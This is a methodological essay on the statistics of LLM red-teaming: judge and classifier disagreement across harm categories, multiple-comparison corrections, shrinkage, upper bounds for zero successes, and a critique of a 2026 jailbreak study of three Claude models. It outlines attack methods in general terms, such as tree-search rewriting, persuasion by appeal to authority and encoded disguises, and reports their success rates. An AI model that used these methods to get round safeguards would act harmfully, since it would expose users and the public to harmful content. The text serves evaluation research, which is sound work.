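OpenAI's tool gave an overall success rate of 5.6%, close to the 4.6% from the hand labels, even though most of the responses it counted as successes were not. The rates were close because the tool's false alarms offset the successes it missed. An overall rate can therefore look right when the results by category are badly wrong.

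The eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but in 918 of these they all labelled the attack a failure. The other 112 responses included 39 of the 48 successes, so high agreement between judges may mean only that most attacks fail obviously. Large differences between attacks remained whichever judge was used. According to all eight, an attack that edits the model to stop it refusing had a success rate between 58 and 91 percentage points higher than the attack that searches for characters to add.

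These error rates depend on one person's labels, and that person applied different standards to different harms. For weapons or hacking, a response counted as a success if it gave steps towards the goal, even if they would not work. For fake news, a response had to be capable of causing harm, so an obvious joke did not count. Both rules are reasonable, but a comparison between hacking and fake news partly reflects the difference between the rules.

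Few researchers state such rules. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 adopted a definition from earlier work, 18 let the model that judged the responses determine what counted as harm, and 23 gave no definition. Researchers who rely on a judge model in this way may not know which harms it covers.

### Three judges on the same responses

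Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, provide results from three judges for 20 kinds of harm. They tested whether giving a model documents to consult makes it less safe. Five small, openly available models answered 346 harmful questions under four conditions, such as with a document that contained the answer or with unrelated documents. Three safety classifiers then judged the same responses. For the kinds of harm shown below, each percentage is based on 400 responses:

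| Responses judged unsafe | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All 20 kinds of harm | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma give fairly similar overall rates but different results for individual harms. With Llama Guard 3, fraud and chemical weapons look about equally risky. With ShieldGemma, the models seem almost perfectly safe on fraud and worse on chemical weapons than on nearly anything else. ShieldGemma's policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, but not fraud, which probably explains why it flagged only one of the 400 fraud responses.

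The study has no human labels for harmfulness, so it can't show which classifier is right about chemical weapons or assault. But the differences are much too large to be due to chance. A developer could choose a classifier that makes almost any of these categories look good.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser combined the classifiers by majority vote, counting a response as unsafe if at least two of the three flagged it. This helps with random errors but not with a missing policy. Since ShieldGemma almost never flags fraud, a fraud response counts as unsafe only if both of the other classifiers flag it. The majority-vote rate for fraud was 13.0%, lower than the rate from either of those two alone. For chemical weapons, where any two of the three could form a majority, the rate was 21.5%.

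Comparisons between the four conditions were more stable, with similar overall trends whichever classifier the researchers used. Every condition used the same questions, so a classifier's blind spots affected them all. A classifier good enough to compare two versions of a model on the same requests may still be too uneven to compare harm categories.

### Checking the judge by category

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack. A report that compares harm categories needs the same check for each category. To do this, people label a random sample of the responses that the judge marked as successes and another of those it marked as failures. The samples must include enough real successes, because even if the judge correctly marks 18 of 20, the 95% Wilson interval for its true positive rate is 70% to 97%.

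With both error rates, a team can turn the formula around to estimate the true success rate:

True rate = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For misinformation in the earlier example, this gives (7.6 − 2) ÷ (30 − 2), or 20%, which is the true rate. But dividing by 0.28 also makes the standard error more than three times as large, before allowing for uncertainty in the error rates. A judge with no policy on a category may detect so few successes that no correction is possible. The report should then list that category as not measured, because a rate near zero would look like safety.

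## How should a report correct for many comparisons?

Even with an accurate judge and the right test, each of the ten tests in a report on ten harm categories can produce a false finding by chance. By the formula given earlier, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one false finding. Researchers can correct for this by lowering the p-value threshold for each test, but this also makes real differences harder to detect.

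### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in a family, the set of tests that researchers correct together. If reports hold this rate to 5%, at most one in 20 will contain a false finding.

The false discovery rate is the average share of findings that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no findings. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed it in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995) because one error does not always spoil a conclusion. For example, a red team's list of 20 weak categories is still useful if one of them is a false alarm.

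The two rates are equal when no real differences exist, because every finding is then false. When some differences are real, the false discovery rate is lower, so a correction that controls only this rate can be less strict. But the false discovery rate is an average over many studies, so a single report with five findings might have no false ones, one (20%), or more.

### Three corrections on the same ten p-values

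Suppose a red team tests whether a safety fix changed the attack success rate in each of ten harm categories. Without correction, seven categories have p-values below 0.05. The table lists them from the smallest p-value to the largest, with the limit that each must meet under three corrections:

| Category | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
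| Fraud | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| Hacking | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| Harassment | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| Privacy | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| Hate speech | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| Weapons | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| Self-harm | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| Misinformation | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| Drugs | 0.38 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
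| Copyright | 0.74 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| Categories that pass | 7 uncorrected | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the significance threshold for every category. With ten tests, the threshold is 0.005, and the results for fraud and hacking meet it. At this threshold, each test has a 0.5% chance of a false finding, so the chance of at least one across all ten is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

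Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 10, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 9, then 0.05 ÷ 8, and so on until a p-value is above its threshold. That category and every category with a larger p-value count as not significant. Harassment passes at the third step (0.006 against 0.0063), but privacy fails at the fourth.

Holm's procedure also keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%. Suppose the fix changed three categories and left seven alone. The first false finding can come no later than the fourth step, where the limit is 0.05 ÷ 7. The chance that any of the seven unchanged categories has a p-value within that limit is at most 7 × 0.05 ÷ 7, or 5%. Holm's procedure never yields fewer findings than Bonferroni and needs no extra assumptions, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni for a plain list of tests.

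The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. The limit for the smallest p-value is 0.05 × 1 ÷ 10, for the second smallest 0.05 × 2 ÷ 10, and so on. The researcher finds the last row whose p-value is at or below its limit, then counts that row and every row above it as significant, even any that missed their own limits. Here that row is hate speech, so five categories pass.

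If the threshold for all ten categories were 0.020, the p-value for hate speech, the ten tests would produce at most 0.2 false findings on average, which is 4% of the five findings. Moving the threshold to 0.031 to include weapons would raise that maximum to 0.31 among six findings, or 5.2%, which is just over the 5% limit.

According to *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, this procedure works for independent or positively correlated tests, and a stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli covers other cases. Tests on separate sets of requests are roughly independent, but comparisons of several models with each other are not, because an unlucky result for model B makes it look worse than A and makes C look better than B. The stricter version would accept only the fraud result, which is fewer results than Bonferroni would accept.

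### Testing in a fixed order

A team that cares more about some categories can rank all the categories in its plan and test them in that order. The team tests each category at the full 0.05 level but must stop at the first result that isn't significant. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) describes this as the fixed-sequence method. The method controls the family-wise error rate because a false finding can occur only if the first unchanged category in the sequence gives a significant result, which has a 5% chance.

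Suppose the plan lists weapons, self-harm, fraud, hacking and misinformation first, in that order. The first four pass and misinformation fails, so testing stops. Weapons and self-harm, which failed all three corrections in the table, now count as significant. If the plan had put misinformation first, no category would pass. In an FDA example, the first p-value is 0.59 and the second is 0.001, and the second finding does not count because the first test failed.

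The order must come from a dated plan, because a team that chose it after seeing the p-values could make all seven uncorrected findings pass.

Giving important categories a larger share of the total 0.05 limit is a less risky way to favour them. Under a weighted Bonferroni correction, the plan could set a limit of 0.04 for weapons and divide the remaining 0.01 equally among the other nine categories, or about 0.0011 each. Weapons and fraud would then pass.

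### Which comparisons belong in the family?

All these corrections depend on the number of tests, so leaving some out makes the remaining results look stronger. If the team dropped misinformation, drugs and copyright from its report and corrected for seven tests, three categories would pass under Bonferroni, four under Holm and all seven under Benjamini-Hochberg. The family of tests must include every comparison the team made and could have reported as a finding, whether or not it appears in the report.

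Prompt variants also count toward the number of tests. If the ten p-values came from the most successful of three attacks, the family has 30 tests. The first limit under Bonferroni or Holm then falls to 0.0017, and only the fraud category passes.

Adding tests can mislead too. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, each added strong finding raises the limits for the rest. An eleventh category with a p-value near zero would move weapons from sixth to seventh place and raise its limit from 0.030 to 0.0318, so weapons would pass. A team could exploit this by adding a category in which the fix was certain to work, though Holm's procedure would still stop at privacy.

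Benjamini and Hochberg's example has a milder version of this feature. A trial of two treatments for heart attack in 421 patients made 15 comparisons of events after treatment began. The p-value for deaths was 0.0095, which is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033. It passes under their procedure because three other comparisons, on allergic reactions and bleeding, had smaller p-values, which raised the limit for deaths to 0.013. Readers who care only about deaths might wonder why fewer allergic reactions should make the finding on deaths more credible.

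A report doesn't need to correct every result for multiple comparisons. The FDA asks for no correction of exploratory results, because they generally don't support conclusions. It also asks for none when a claim requires every test to succeed. For example, the claim "The new model is safer in all ten categories" requires all ten p-values to be below 0.05, so the ten tests give only one chance of a false claim. Such claims are hard to establish, because if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement and the tests are independent, all ten will succeed only 11% of the time.

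Statisticians disagree about how much correction researchers need. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021) argue in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that the answer depends on how much extra hypotheses add to a study's cost. Their model supports a full correction such as Bonferroni when a study costs the same however many hypotheses it tests, and no correction when the cost rises in proportion to the number of hypotheses. Using real costs from drug approval and social programme evaluations, they conclude that some correction is appropriate, but less than standard practice implies.

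By this argument, red-team reports need more correction than most trials, because dividing saved responses into new categories takes almost no work, though writing 200 new requests for a category does take work.

### Two corrections from 2026

The *evalci* re-analysis of a public ranking covered nine language models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. It highlighted the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, but the library applied Holm's procedure to all 36 pairs of models. Three of the eight gaps had an adjusted p-value of 0.065, which readers can compare directly with 0.05 because it already includes the correction.

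The size of the family made no difference to those three gaps. All the other comparisons passed easily, so Holm's procedure multiplied the smallest of the last three p-values by three, as it would have in a family of eight. The choice of error rate mattered more. Ordinary tests on the published scores give the three gaps p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure passes every comparison when the largest p-value is below 0.05, so all 36 would have passed.

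The re-analysis may also understate how clearly the models differ, because their answers to individual questions were not public and the library could not use the more sensitive paired comparison that Miller recommends.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, corrected 13 tests for multiple comparisons. The study examined whether prompting models to check for missing evidence would reduce "unsafe overconfidence" in medical advice, such as a firm diagnosis based on too little information. Four models each answered 300 questions with and without the prompt. The share of overconfident answers fell from 49.3% to 24.7% with the prompt.

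The 13 tests consisted of one overall test, four for individual models, three for datasets and five for question types. Twelve were significant under both the Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections. The exception was the test on cases with complete information, where the rate fell only from 64.0% to 57.3% (Holm-adjusted p = 0.16). Holm's procedure leaves the largest p-value in a family unchanged when all the others pass, so this result was not significant before correction either.

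The correction therefore changed none of the conclusions, but using a second judge nearly halved the main result, from an overall reduction of 24.7 percentage points to 13.1. Correcting for many comparisons accounts only for chance, so a result can remain significant after the strictest correction even when much of its size depends on the choice of judge.

### Correcting the estimates instead

The Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections change which results count as significant, but not the success rates. A category with 5 successes in 10 attempts still appears as 50%, even if luck explains much of it. Shrinkage moves such estimates towards the overall rate, most strongly for categories with the least data.

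A simple version adds imaginary requests to each category. Suppose the overall success rate is 20% and the team gives that rate the weight of 20 requests, which is the same as adding 4 successes in 20:

Shrunk rate = (5 + 4) ÷ (10 + 20) = 30%

A category with 50 successes in 100 requests would fall only to 45%, and one with 0 in 10 would rise to 13%. The imaginary requests are a prior, which describes what rates are plausible before looking at the category's own data. A prior worth 20 requests at 20% implies that true rates across categories have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

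A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel model, uses the data to estimate how strongly to pull the categories' rates toward each other. It pulls them strongly if they vary no more than chance would explain, and barely changes them if they vary much more than that.

#### The case for skipping the usual corrections

*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) argues that a good hierarchical model makes separate corrections unnecessary. Traditional corrections guard against declaring a difference when the true difference is exactly zero, but two schools, or two harm categories, almost never have exactly the same true rate. The errors that matter in practice are getting the direction of a difference wrong or badly misjudging its size, and the model's shrinkage reduces both.

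They tested this by simulating an experiment on exam coaching in eight schools, where the true effects varied little compared with the noise. With ordinary tests, at least one of the 28 comparisons between schools was significant in 47% of simulations. With the hierarchical model, this happened in 5%. Of the significant differences from ordinary tests, 63% pointed in the right direction, compared with 89% of those from the model.

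The model also adapts to the amount of data, which Bonferroni does not. For two groups measured equally well, shrinkage multiplies the z-score of the difference between them by

1 ÷ √(1 + noise variance ÷ true variance)

With 10 requests per category and the prior above, a difference needs an ordinary z-score of about 3.5 to be significant after shrinkage. This is slightly stricter than the threshold of about 3.3 under a Bonferroni correction for all 45 pairs of ten categories. With 100 requests per category, the model's threshold falls to about 2.2, while the Bonferroni threshold stays at about 3.3. Gelman and colleagues compared mathematics scores across US states, where the true differences are large, and found a greater number of clear differences with their model than with a false discovery rate correction.

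Researchers sometimes apply this argument where it doesn't hold. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a study of how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general claims, skips correction because its mixed models include random effects for participants and for the conclusions they read. Those effects shrink the estimates for individual participants and conclusions, but not a comparison between whole groups that enters the model as a fixed effect. The mixed-effects model in the previous section also treats harm categories as fixed effects, so a team that wants to shrink its category estimates has to make the categories random effects.

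#### When one category really is different

Shrinkage works well on average but badly for a true outlier. Suppose nine categories have a true success rate of 20% and weapons has a true rate of 50%, with 10 requests in each. With the same prior, the typical error for an ordinary category falls from 12.6 percentage points to 4.2. For weapons it rises from 15.8 points to 20.7, because the estimate averages 30%. This hides most of the gap between weapons and the other categories, which the red team needed to find.

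This problem arises because the simple models that Gelman and colleagues use treat groups as exchangeable, meaning nobody has reason beforehand to expect one to be higher than another. They acknowledge this assumption and warn against treating 120 combinations of outcome, treatment, sex and race as 120 exchangeable groups. A table of 3 models, 4 attacks and 10 harm categories also has 120 cells, and developers are known to guard some categories more heavily than others.

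A better model would include known facts about each category, such as its severity or whether the developer trained against it, and would shrink the weapons rate towards the rates of similar categories instead of the overall average. A prior that allows occasional extreme rates also helps, because it shrinks outlying categories less. With 10 requests, however, no model can reliably distinguish an unusual rate from chance. A report should print the raw counts beside the shrunken rates, and the team should retest any striking category.

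### Subgroups found in the data

Sometimes the search also creates the subgroup, as when a team combines harm categories into whichever group looks weakest. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, offer a way to correct the resulting estimate without new data. They studied searches for groups of patients whom a treatment seems to harm. Applied to harm categories, their method would work roughly like this:

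1. Choose the group with the highest success rate.
2. Give the requests random new weights, recalculate every group's rate, and choose the highest again.
3. Record how far the new winner's rate has risen above its original rate.
4. Repeat many times and subtract the average rise from the reported estimate.

The average rise estimates the winner's curse, because luck inflates the result of the repeated search in the same way as it inflated the first. In simulations where the treatment had no effect in the subgroup of interest, three search methods overstated the hazard ratio by 57% to 63%. After correction, the average estimates were within 10% of the true value.

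The correction fixes the estimated size of a finding, but it does not stop a false finding from being reported. In the same simulations, the three methods wrongly declared a harmful subgroup 66%, 70% and 98% of the time. The simulations used deliberately permissive settings, but a red team's search is also permissive if it has no restrictions.

The same researchers address that decision in *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026). For one of the methods, they calculate how extreme the most striking candidate subgroup would look by chance, and set the threshold for declaring a subgroup accordingly. They also give bounds for the patients outside the subgroup, because removing the worst-looking group makes the rest look better than they are. In the earlier example of 16 categories with a true success rate of 20%, the highest observed rate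 averages 44%, so the other 15 average only 18.4%.

These methods are new, and their guarantees are clearest when the researchers list the possible subgroups before seeing any outcomes. Red teams can usually write more requests, and testing on a fresh sample is simpler and more convincing than using these methods.

### What zero successes can show

A category with no successes needs a bound more than an estimate. If the true success rate is p, the chance that all n independent requests fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

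Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 0 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 26%. If a report gives bounds for ten categories and is meant to provide 95% confidence that all of them hold, the Bonferroni correction replaces 0.05 with 0.005, which raises this bound to 41%.

| Requests, all failed | Bound for one category named in advance | Bound when ten are bounded together |
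|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 41% |
| 20 | 14% | 23% |
| 50 | 6% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.8% |

The larger bound is the right one when a developer looks through ten categories and praises the model for the ones with no successes. If every category had a true rate of 26%, the chance that at least one showed no successes in 10 requests would be 40%. Kaur's figure of 299 requests to rule out a 1% success rate applies to a single category. Ruling out that rate for ten categories together takes 528 requests in each.

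A developer who plans in advance to claim that every category's success rate is below 26% can use the smaller bound, because the claim requires zero successes in all ten categories. That requirement is hard to meet. Even if each true rate were only 5%, the chance of no successes in all 100 requests would be less than 1%.

Both bounds assume that the judge detects every success. If it detects only 30%, as in the earlier example of misinformation, zero detected successes in 10 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to 86%. A judge's perfect score can also be uncertain. In one sample, the main judge in Afrasyab's study detected all six responses that most of the doctors had labelled unsafe, but the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 61% to 100%.

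Shrinkage is a poor basis for a safety assurance because the estimate can depend mostly on the prior. If 0 of 10 requests succeed, a prior equivalent to 20 requests with a 20% success rate gives an estimate of 13%, while an equally weighted prior with a 1% rate gives 0.7%.

### Could strict correction hide danger?

In safety work, missing a real weakness can do far more harm than raising a false alarm, and strict correction makes misses more common. Suppose attacks succeed on 20% of weapons requests to a new model, up from 10% for the previous model. With 200 requests for each model, an uncorrected test has about an 80% chance of detecting the rise, but a Bonferroni correction for ten categories lowers that chance to about 50%. If the corrected test misses the rise, the developer could truthfully reassure readers that "no category showed a significant deterioration after correction", even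 though attacks on weapons requests had become twice as likely to succeed.

The objection is correct about the search for weaknesses. When the next step is only to run more requests, the threshold for retesting should depend on the relative harm of missing a real deterioration and retesting unnecessarily. If missing one would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary retest, a retest is worthwhile whenever the probability of a real deterioration is above about 1%. That calculation gives no reason to require a p-value below 0.05, let alone 0.005.

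False alarms do cause problems, however, especially if a developer responds by changing the model instead of retesting it. In Afrasyab's study, the prompt that halved overconfidence also cut correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3% on cases with enough information to answer. A fix for a weakness that doesn't exist could similarly worsen a model's performance, with no benefit.

The trade-off also appears in the second paper by León and Anderson. In simulated trials with a truly harmed subgroup, the rule that chose the largest qualifying group captured 84% to 90% of the harmed patients, but it also wrongly included more than half of the others. The rule that chose the smallest group wrongly included fewer than 10% of the others but captured only 24% to 36% of the harmed patients. Neither rule is better for every purpose, and the same is true of corrections:

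| Purpose | Suitable correction |
|---|---|
| Show that a model can fail in some category | None, but a person should check the response |
| Find categories that need more testing | A loose false discovery rate, then a retest on new requests |
| Rank models, or claim that an attack is better in certain categories | Holm or a fixed order, across every comparison made |
| Assure readers that certain categories are safe | Bounds that hold for all the tested categories together |

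The false discovery rate suits screening because it measures how much of the team's follow-up work will be wasted. *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA* recommends it for genetics and brain imaging because researchers in those fields pick candidates from a large set and then test them more rigorously. At a false discovery rate of 10%, seven of the ten categories in the earlier table would go forward. The team would then send new requests in those seven and apply Holm's procedure to the new p-values, starting at 0.05 ÷ 7. It would not need to correct for the other three, because the new requests serve as a confirmation sample.

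Screening results should not go straight into an abstract. A false discovery rate of 5% applies to the whole list of findings, and the weakest finding on the list is more likely to be false than the strongest. An author who wants to name a single category needs a family-wise correction or a retest.

A stricter correction makes it easier for a developer to say that a search for weaknesses found none, but harder to give an assurance that success rates are low, because it raises the upper bounds on those rates. To give such an assurance, the developer who found "no significant deterioration" on weapons would have to show how large a rise the data could rule out. With 200 requests per model and observed rates of 10% and 15%, the 95% interval for the change would run from about −1 to 11 percentage points, or from about −4 to 14 after a Bonferroni correction for ten categories. Neither interval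 rules out a doubling of the success rate.

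## What does a real red-team study look like when reported by these rules?

A forest plot shows the result for every harm category on one chart, next to the overall result. Wang and colleagues recommend it for subgroup results in medical journals. Of the 59 trials with subgroup analyses in their audit, only 25 consistently reported the treatment's effect within each subgroup, and 13 never did.

### How to read and build a forest plot

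Suppose the chart compares two models. Each row has a marker at the ratio of their attack success rates, and a horizontal line through the marker shows its 95% confidence interval. One vertical line marks a ratio of 1, where the models would be equal, and another marks the overall ratio.

A category may differ from the rest if its row's interval excludes the overall ratio. Whether the interval crosses 1 doesn't show such a difference, for the same reason that separate p-values don't. With ten intervals, at least one can easily miss the overall ratio by chance, so the interaction test is needed to decide whether the categories differ.

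A chart that allows these checks needs the following:

1. The overall result is in the top row, and its vertical line runs through all the others.
2. Every category has a row, in the order given in the plan. Sorting the rows by result would draw attention to the extremes.
3. Each row gives the number of successes and attempts for both models, so readers can recalculate it.
4. Each estimate has an interval.
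5. Ratios go on a log scale, where doubling and halving are the same distance from 1. On an ordinary scale, a ratio of 4 is three units from 1 and a ratio of ¼ is only three quarters of a unit away, though the differences are equally large. Success rates and gaps in percentage points can go on an ordinary scale.
6. One interaction test for all the categories appears below the chart.
7. A mark identifies exploratory rows.

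Medical researchers often leave out some of this. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) examined 379 cancer trials with subgroup analyses, 363 of which had forest plots. It found faults in 156 of the plots (43%), including 126 that showed ratios on a linear scale and 61 that lacked the overall result. The share of plots with faults fell from 62% in 2007–2010 to 37% in 2015–2019.

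The statistics behind the charts were worse. The trials evaluated 4,148 subgroup effects, but only one trial corrected for the number of tests, and only 65 trials reported interaction tests. Reports of 55 trials claimed that the effect differed between subgroups, but when Sherry and colleagues checked the intervals against the overall result, the forest plot suggested a difference in only 27 of these trials. They rated 94 of the 101 claims low or very low in credibility, and none high. A single reviewer made these ratings, so some may be wrong, but the overall pattern is clear.

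### A study of three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) is an unusually detailed red-team study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The first version, published in June, tested two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A revised version added Fable 5.1, and a new panel rejudged all the responses.

The study uses 7,826 harmful requests in 10 categories and 55 subcategories. The list builds on *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a test for models that accept images as well as text, which has 9 domains and 50 categories. The difference of one category and five subcategories matches the child safety category, which has five subcategories. HackAgent's *Selecting intent categories*, a documentation page for the institute's testing tool, gives the size of every group. The categories range from 304 requests on intellectual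 property to 1,593 on advice and decisions, and the subcategories from 28 on environmental damage to 599 on physical harm.

The tool uses one language model to attack another. In the "tree search" attack, the attacker model writes several versions of a request, develops the promising ones and drops the rest. In the "persuasion" attack, it rewrites the request once, for example by appealing to authority. The institute also ran PAIR, the repeated-rewriting attack described earlier, and six fixed disguises, such as encoding the request. The disguises succeeded in at most 0.2% of nearly 47,000 attempts on each of the two original models.

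During an attack, a scoring model flags possible successes. In the revised version, five judge models then review each flagged response, and it counts as a success if at least four of them find it harmful. All three models faced tree search and persuasion on the full list of requests:

| Successful attempts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, 7,826 attempts per model | 667 (8.5%) | 393 (5.0%) | 685 (8.8%) |
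| Persuasion, 7,826 attempts per model | 235 (3.0%) | 33 (0.4%) | 597 (7.6%) |
| Both, 15,652 attempts per model | 902 (5.8%) | 426 (2.7%) | 1,282 (8.2%) |

#### What the study does well

The institute publishes a rate and a count for each of the 93 combinations of model, attack and category that it tested, and marks the combinations it did not test. Readers can recalculate most of its results from these figures. The institute bases its ranking on the two attacks it ran on all three models, because PAIR covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, and was not run on Fable 5.1.

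The institute also kept every judge's vote, so it could repeat the comparison at every possible threshold. Fable 5 has the lowest success rate whether a success takes one vote or all five. Fable 5.1 has the highest when a success takes at least three votes, but Opus 4.8 has the highest when it takes only one or two. The institute discloses this reversal, though it may be less important than it seems. With one vote, the rates are 10.39% for Opus 4.8 and 9.91% for Fable 5.1, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.16), and with two votes the rates are even closer.

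The change of judges had a larger effect. The June version had three judges and required two votes, but one judge confirmed 99–100% of the flagged responses, so in practice a response needed only one vote from the other two. The new judges' confirmation rates still range from 20.0% to 66.5%, but no single judge can decide the result.

The study ends with a long list of caveats under the heading "Read before quoting any single number". The most important ones concern changes to the attack between rounds, which limit what the comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 can show.

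#### What the summaries stress

The executive summary of the June version gives four category rates for Opus 4.8. Three are for tree search: 27.6% for child safety, 14.7% for criminal and economic harm, and 13.2% for content such as violence. The fourth is 16.6% for cybersecurity under PAIR. These are the four highest of the 38 cells for that model. The summary gives no category rates for Fable 5, though it names the model's weakest areas. A developer could have used the same table to stress that persuasion failed in all 725 cybersecurity attempts on Fable 5.

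A report on vulnerabilities has good reason to stress the worst cells, and chance had little to do with the highest rate here. With 747 requests, a rate of 27.6% has a standard error of only 1.6 percentage points. But this rate, the most prominent number in the summary, depended heavily on the judges. When the new panel judged the same attacks, successes in that cell fell from 206 to 139, or 18.6%.

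The abstract of the revised version gives no category rates. It focuses on success rates among the prompts each model answered, which raise a different problem, discussed below.

### What radar charts and heat maps leave out

The June version shows its categories on a radar chart, with one spoke per category and one polygon per model. The distance from the centre shows the share of attempts that failed. No counts or intervals appear, so readers can't tell which dents in a polygon might be noise.

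The axis runs from 94% to 100%, so a category where 96% of attempts failed is only a third of the way out from the centre and looks very weak. A polygon's area also misleads, because doubling every distance from the centre quadruples the area, and reordering the spokes can change it without changing any result.

The chart also pools all the attacks, which can make a weakness look small. Six of every eight child safety attempts on Opus 4.8 used the fixed disguises, which almost never worked. Opus 4.8 therefore appears about 96% robust on child safety, although tree search succeeded on 27.6% of the requests in that category. The revised version fixes this by charting only tree search and persuasion.

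A heat map in the June version gives a coloured cell and a rate for each model in each of the 55 subcategories. It shows more detail than a radar chart but again omits counts and intervals, so a subcategory with 30 requests looks as reliable as one with 599.

### Fable 5 against Fable 5.1 as a forest plot

The revised version reports that "Fable 5 leads on nine of ten categories", with child safety as the exception. That is true against Fable 5.1 but not across all three models. On political information, 37 attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 41 against Fable 5, out of 1,068 each.

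The chart below compares the two Fable models, combining the published counts for tree search and persuasion. F5 and F5.1 are the numbers of successful attacks on each model, and "Tries" is the number of attempts per model. The ratio is Fable 5.1's success rate divided by Fable 5's, so values above 1 mean Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable. The categories are in the study's order. All ten rows are exploratory because the comparison was chosen after the results were available.

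```
                        F5  F5.1   Tries   0.5  1    2    4    8    16   32  Ratio (95% interval)
All categories         426  1282   15652        |      -X-                   3.0 (2.7 to 3.4)
Ethical/social          87   249    1976        |     --o-                   2.9 (2.3 to 3.6)
Privacy                  6    11    1008     ---|---o---:----                1.8 (0.7 to 4.9)
Physical safety         37   142    1754        |      -:-o--                3.8 (2.7 to 5.5)
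Criminal/economic       35   275    2034        |       :   ---o--           7.9 (5.6 to 11.1)
Cybersecurity            4    17    1450        |  -----:-o--------          4.3 (1.4 to 12.6)
Political information   41    77    1068        | ---o--:                    1.9 (1.3 to 2.7)
Content/cultural        32   102    1074        |     --o---                 3.2 (2.2 to 4.7)
Intellectual property    3    31     608        |       :--------o--------   10.3 (3.2 to 33.6)
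Decision/cognitive     104   303    3186        |     --o-                   2.9 (2.3 to 3.6)
Child safety            77    75    1494      --o--     :                    1.0 (0.7 to 1.3)

|  equal success rates     :  overall ratio     o  category     X  overall
Interaction test: Q = 93 on 9 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001
```

Eight of the ten differences remain significant after Holm's correction, and in all eight categories attacks succeeded more often on Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity has the largest p-value of the eight, at 0.007. The differences for privacy (p = 0.33) and child safety (p = 0.93) are not significant. It would be more accurate to replace "nine of ten" with "Attacks succeeded more often on Fable 5.1 in eight categories, and the data do not show which model is safer in the other two."

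The interaction test here extends the earlier formula from two categories to ten. For each category, it takes the distance between the logarithm of the ratio and the weighted average of all ten logarithms:

Q = sum of (distance ÷ standard error)²

If the true ratios were all equal, Q would average 9, one less than the number of categories. A value of 93 is far too high to be due to chance, so the gap between the models depends on the category. Most of that value comes from criminal and economic harm, where the ratio is 7.9, and child safety, where it is about 1.

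The unequal category sizes have little effect on the overall ratio. Weighting the ten categories equally would give success rates of 2.5% for Fable 5 and 7.3% for Fable 5.1, a ratio of 2.9 instead of 3.0.

A small medical trial is a good model for wording unresolved rows carefully. *Preventive effect of goshajinkigan on paclitaxel-induced peripheral neuropathy* reported that a herbal medicine seemed to help patients with lung cancer but not those with other cancers. It added that the interaction tests found no evidence of a difference "but did not establish its absence", and explained that only 13 patients had other cancers. For privacy, a report could similarly write: "There were 11 successes against Fable 5.1 and 6 against Fable 5. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.9."

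Two other sentences in the study conflict with its table. One describes persuasion as the most effective attack on Fable 5.1, but tree search succeeded 685 times and persuasion 597 times. The other says that Fable 5.1's exposure to tree search on child safety fell by more than half from its predecessor's, but the drop from 76 to 41 is 46%. These errors are small, and readers can find them only because the institute published its counts.

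#### The child safety tie

The study calls Fable 5.1 the strongest of the three models on child safety, although its lead over Fable 5 is only two successful attacks. Separating the two attacks gives a very different result:

| Child safety | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 76 of 747 (10.2%) | 41 of 747 (5.5%) | 0.54 (0.37 to 0.78) |
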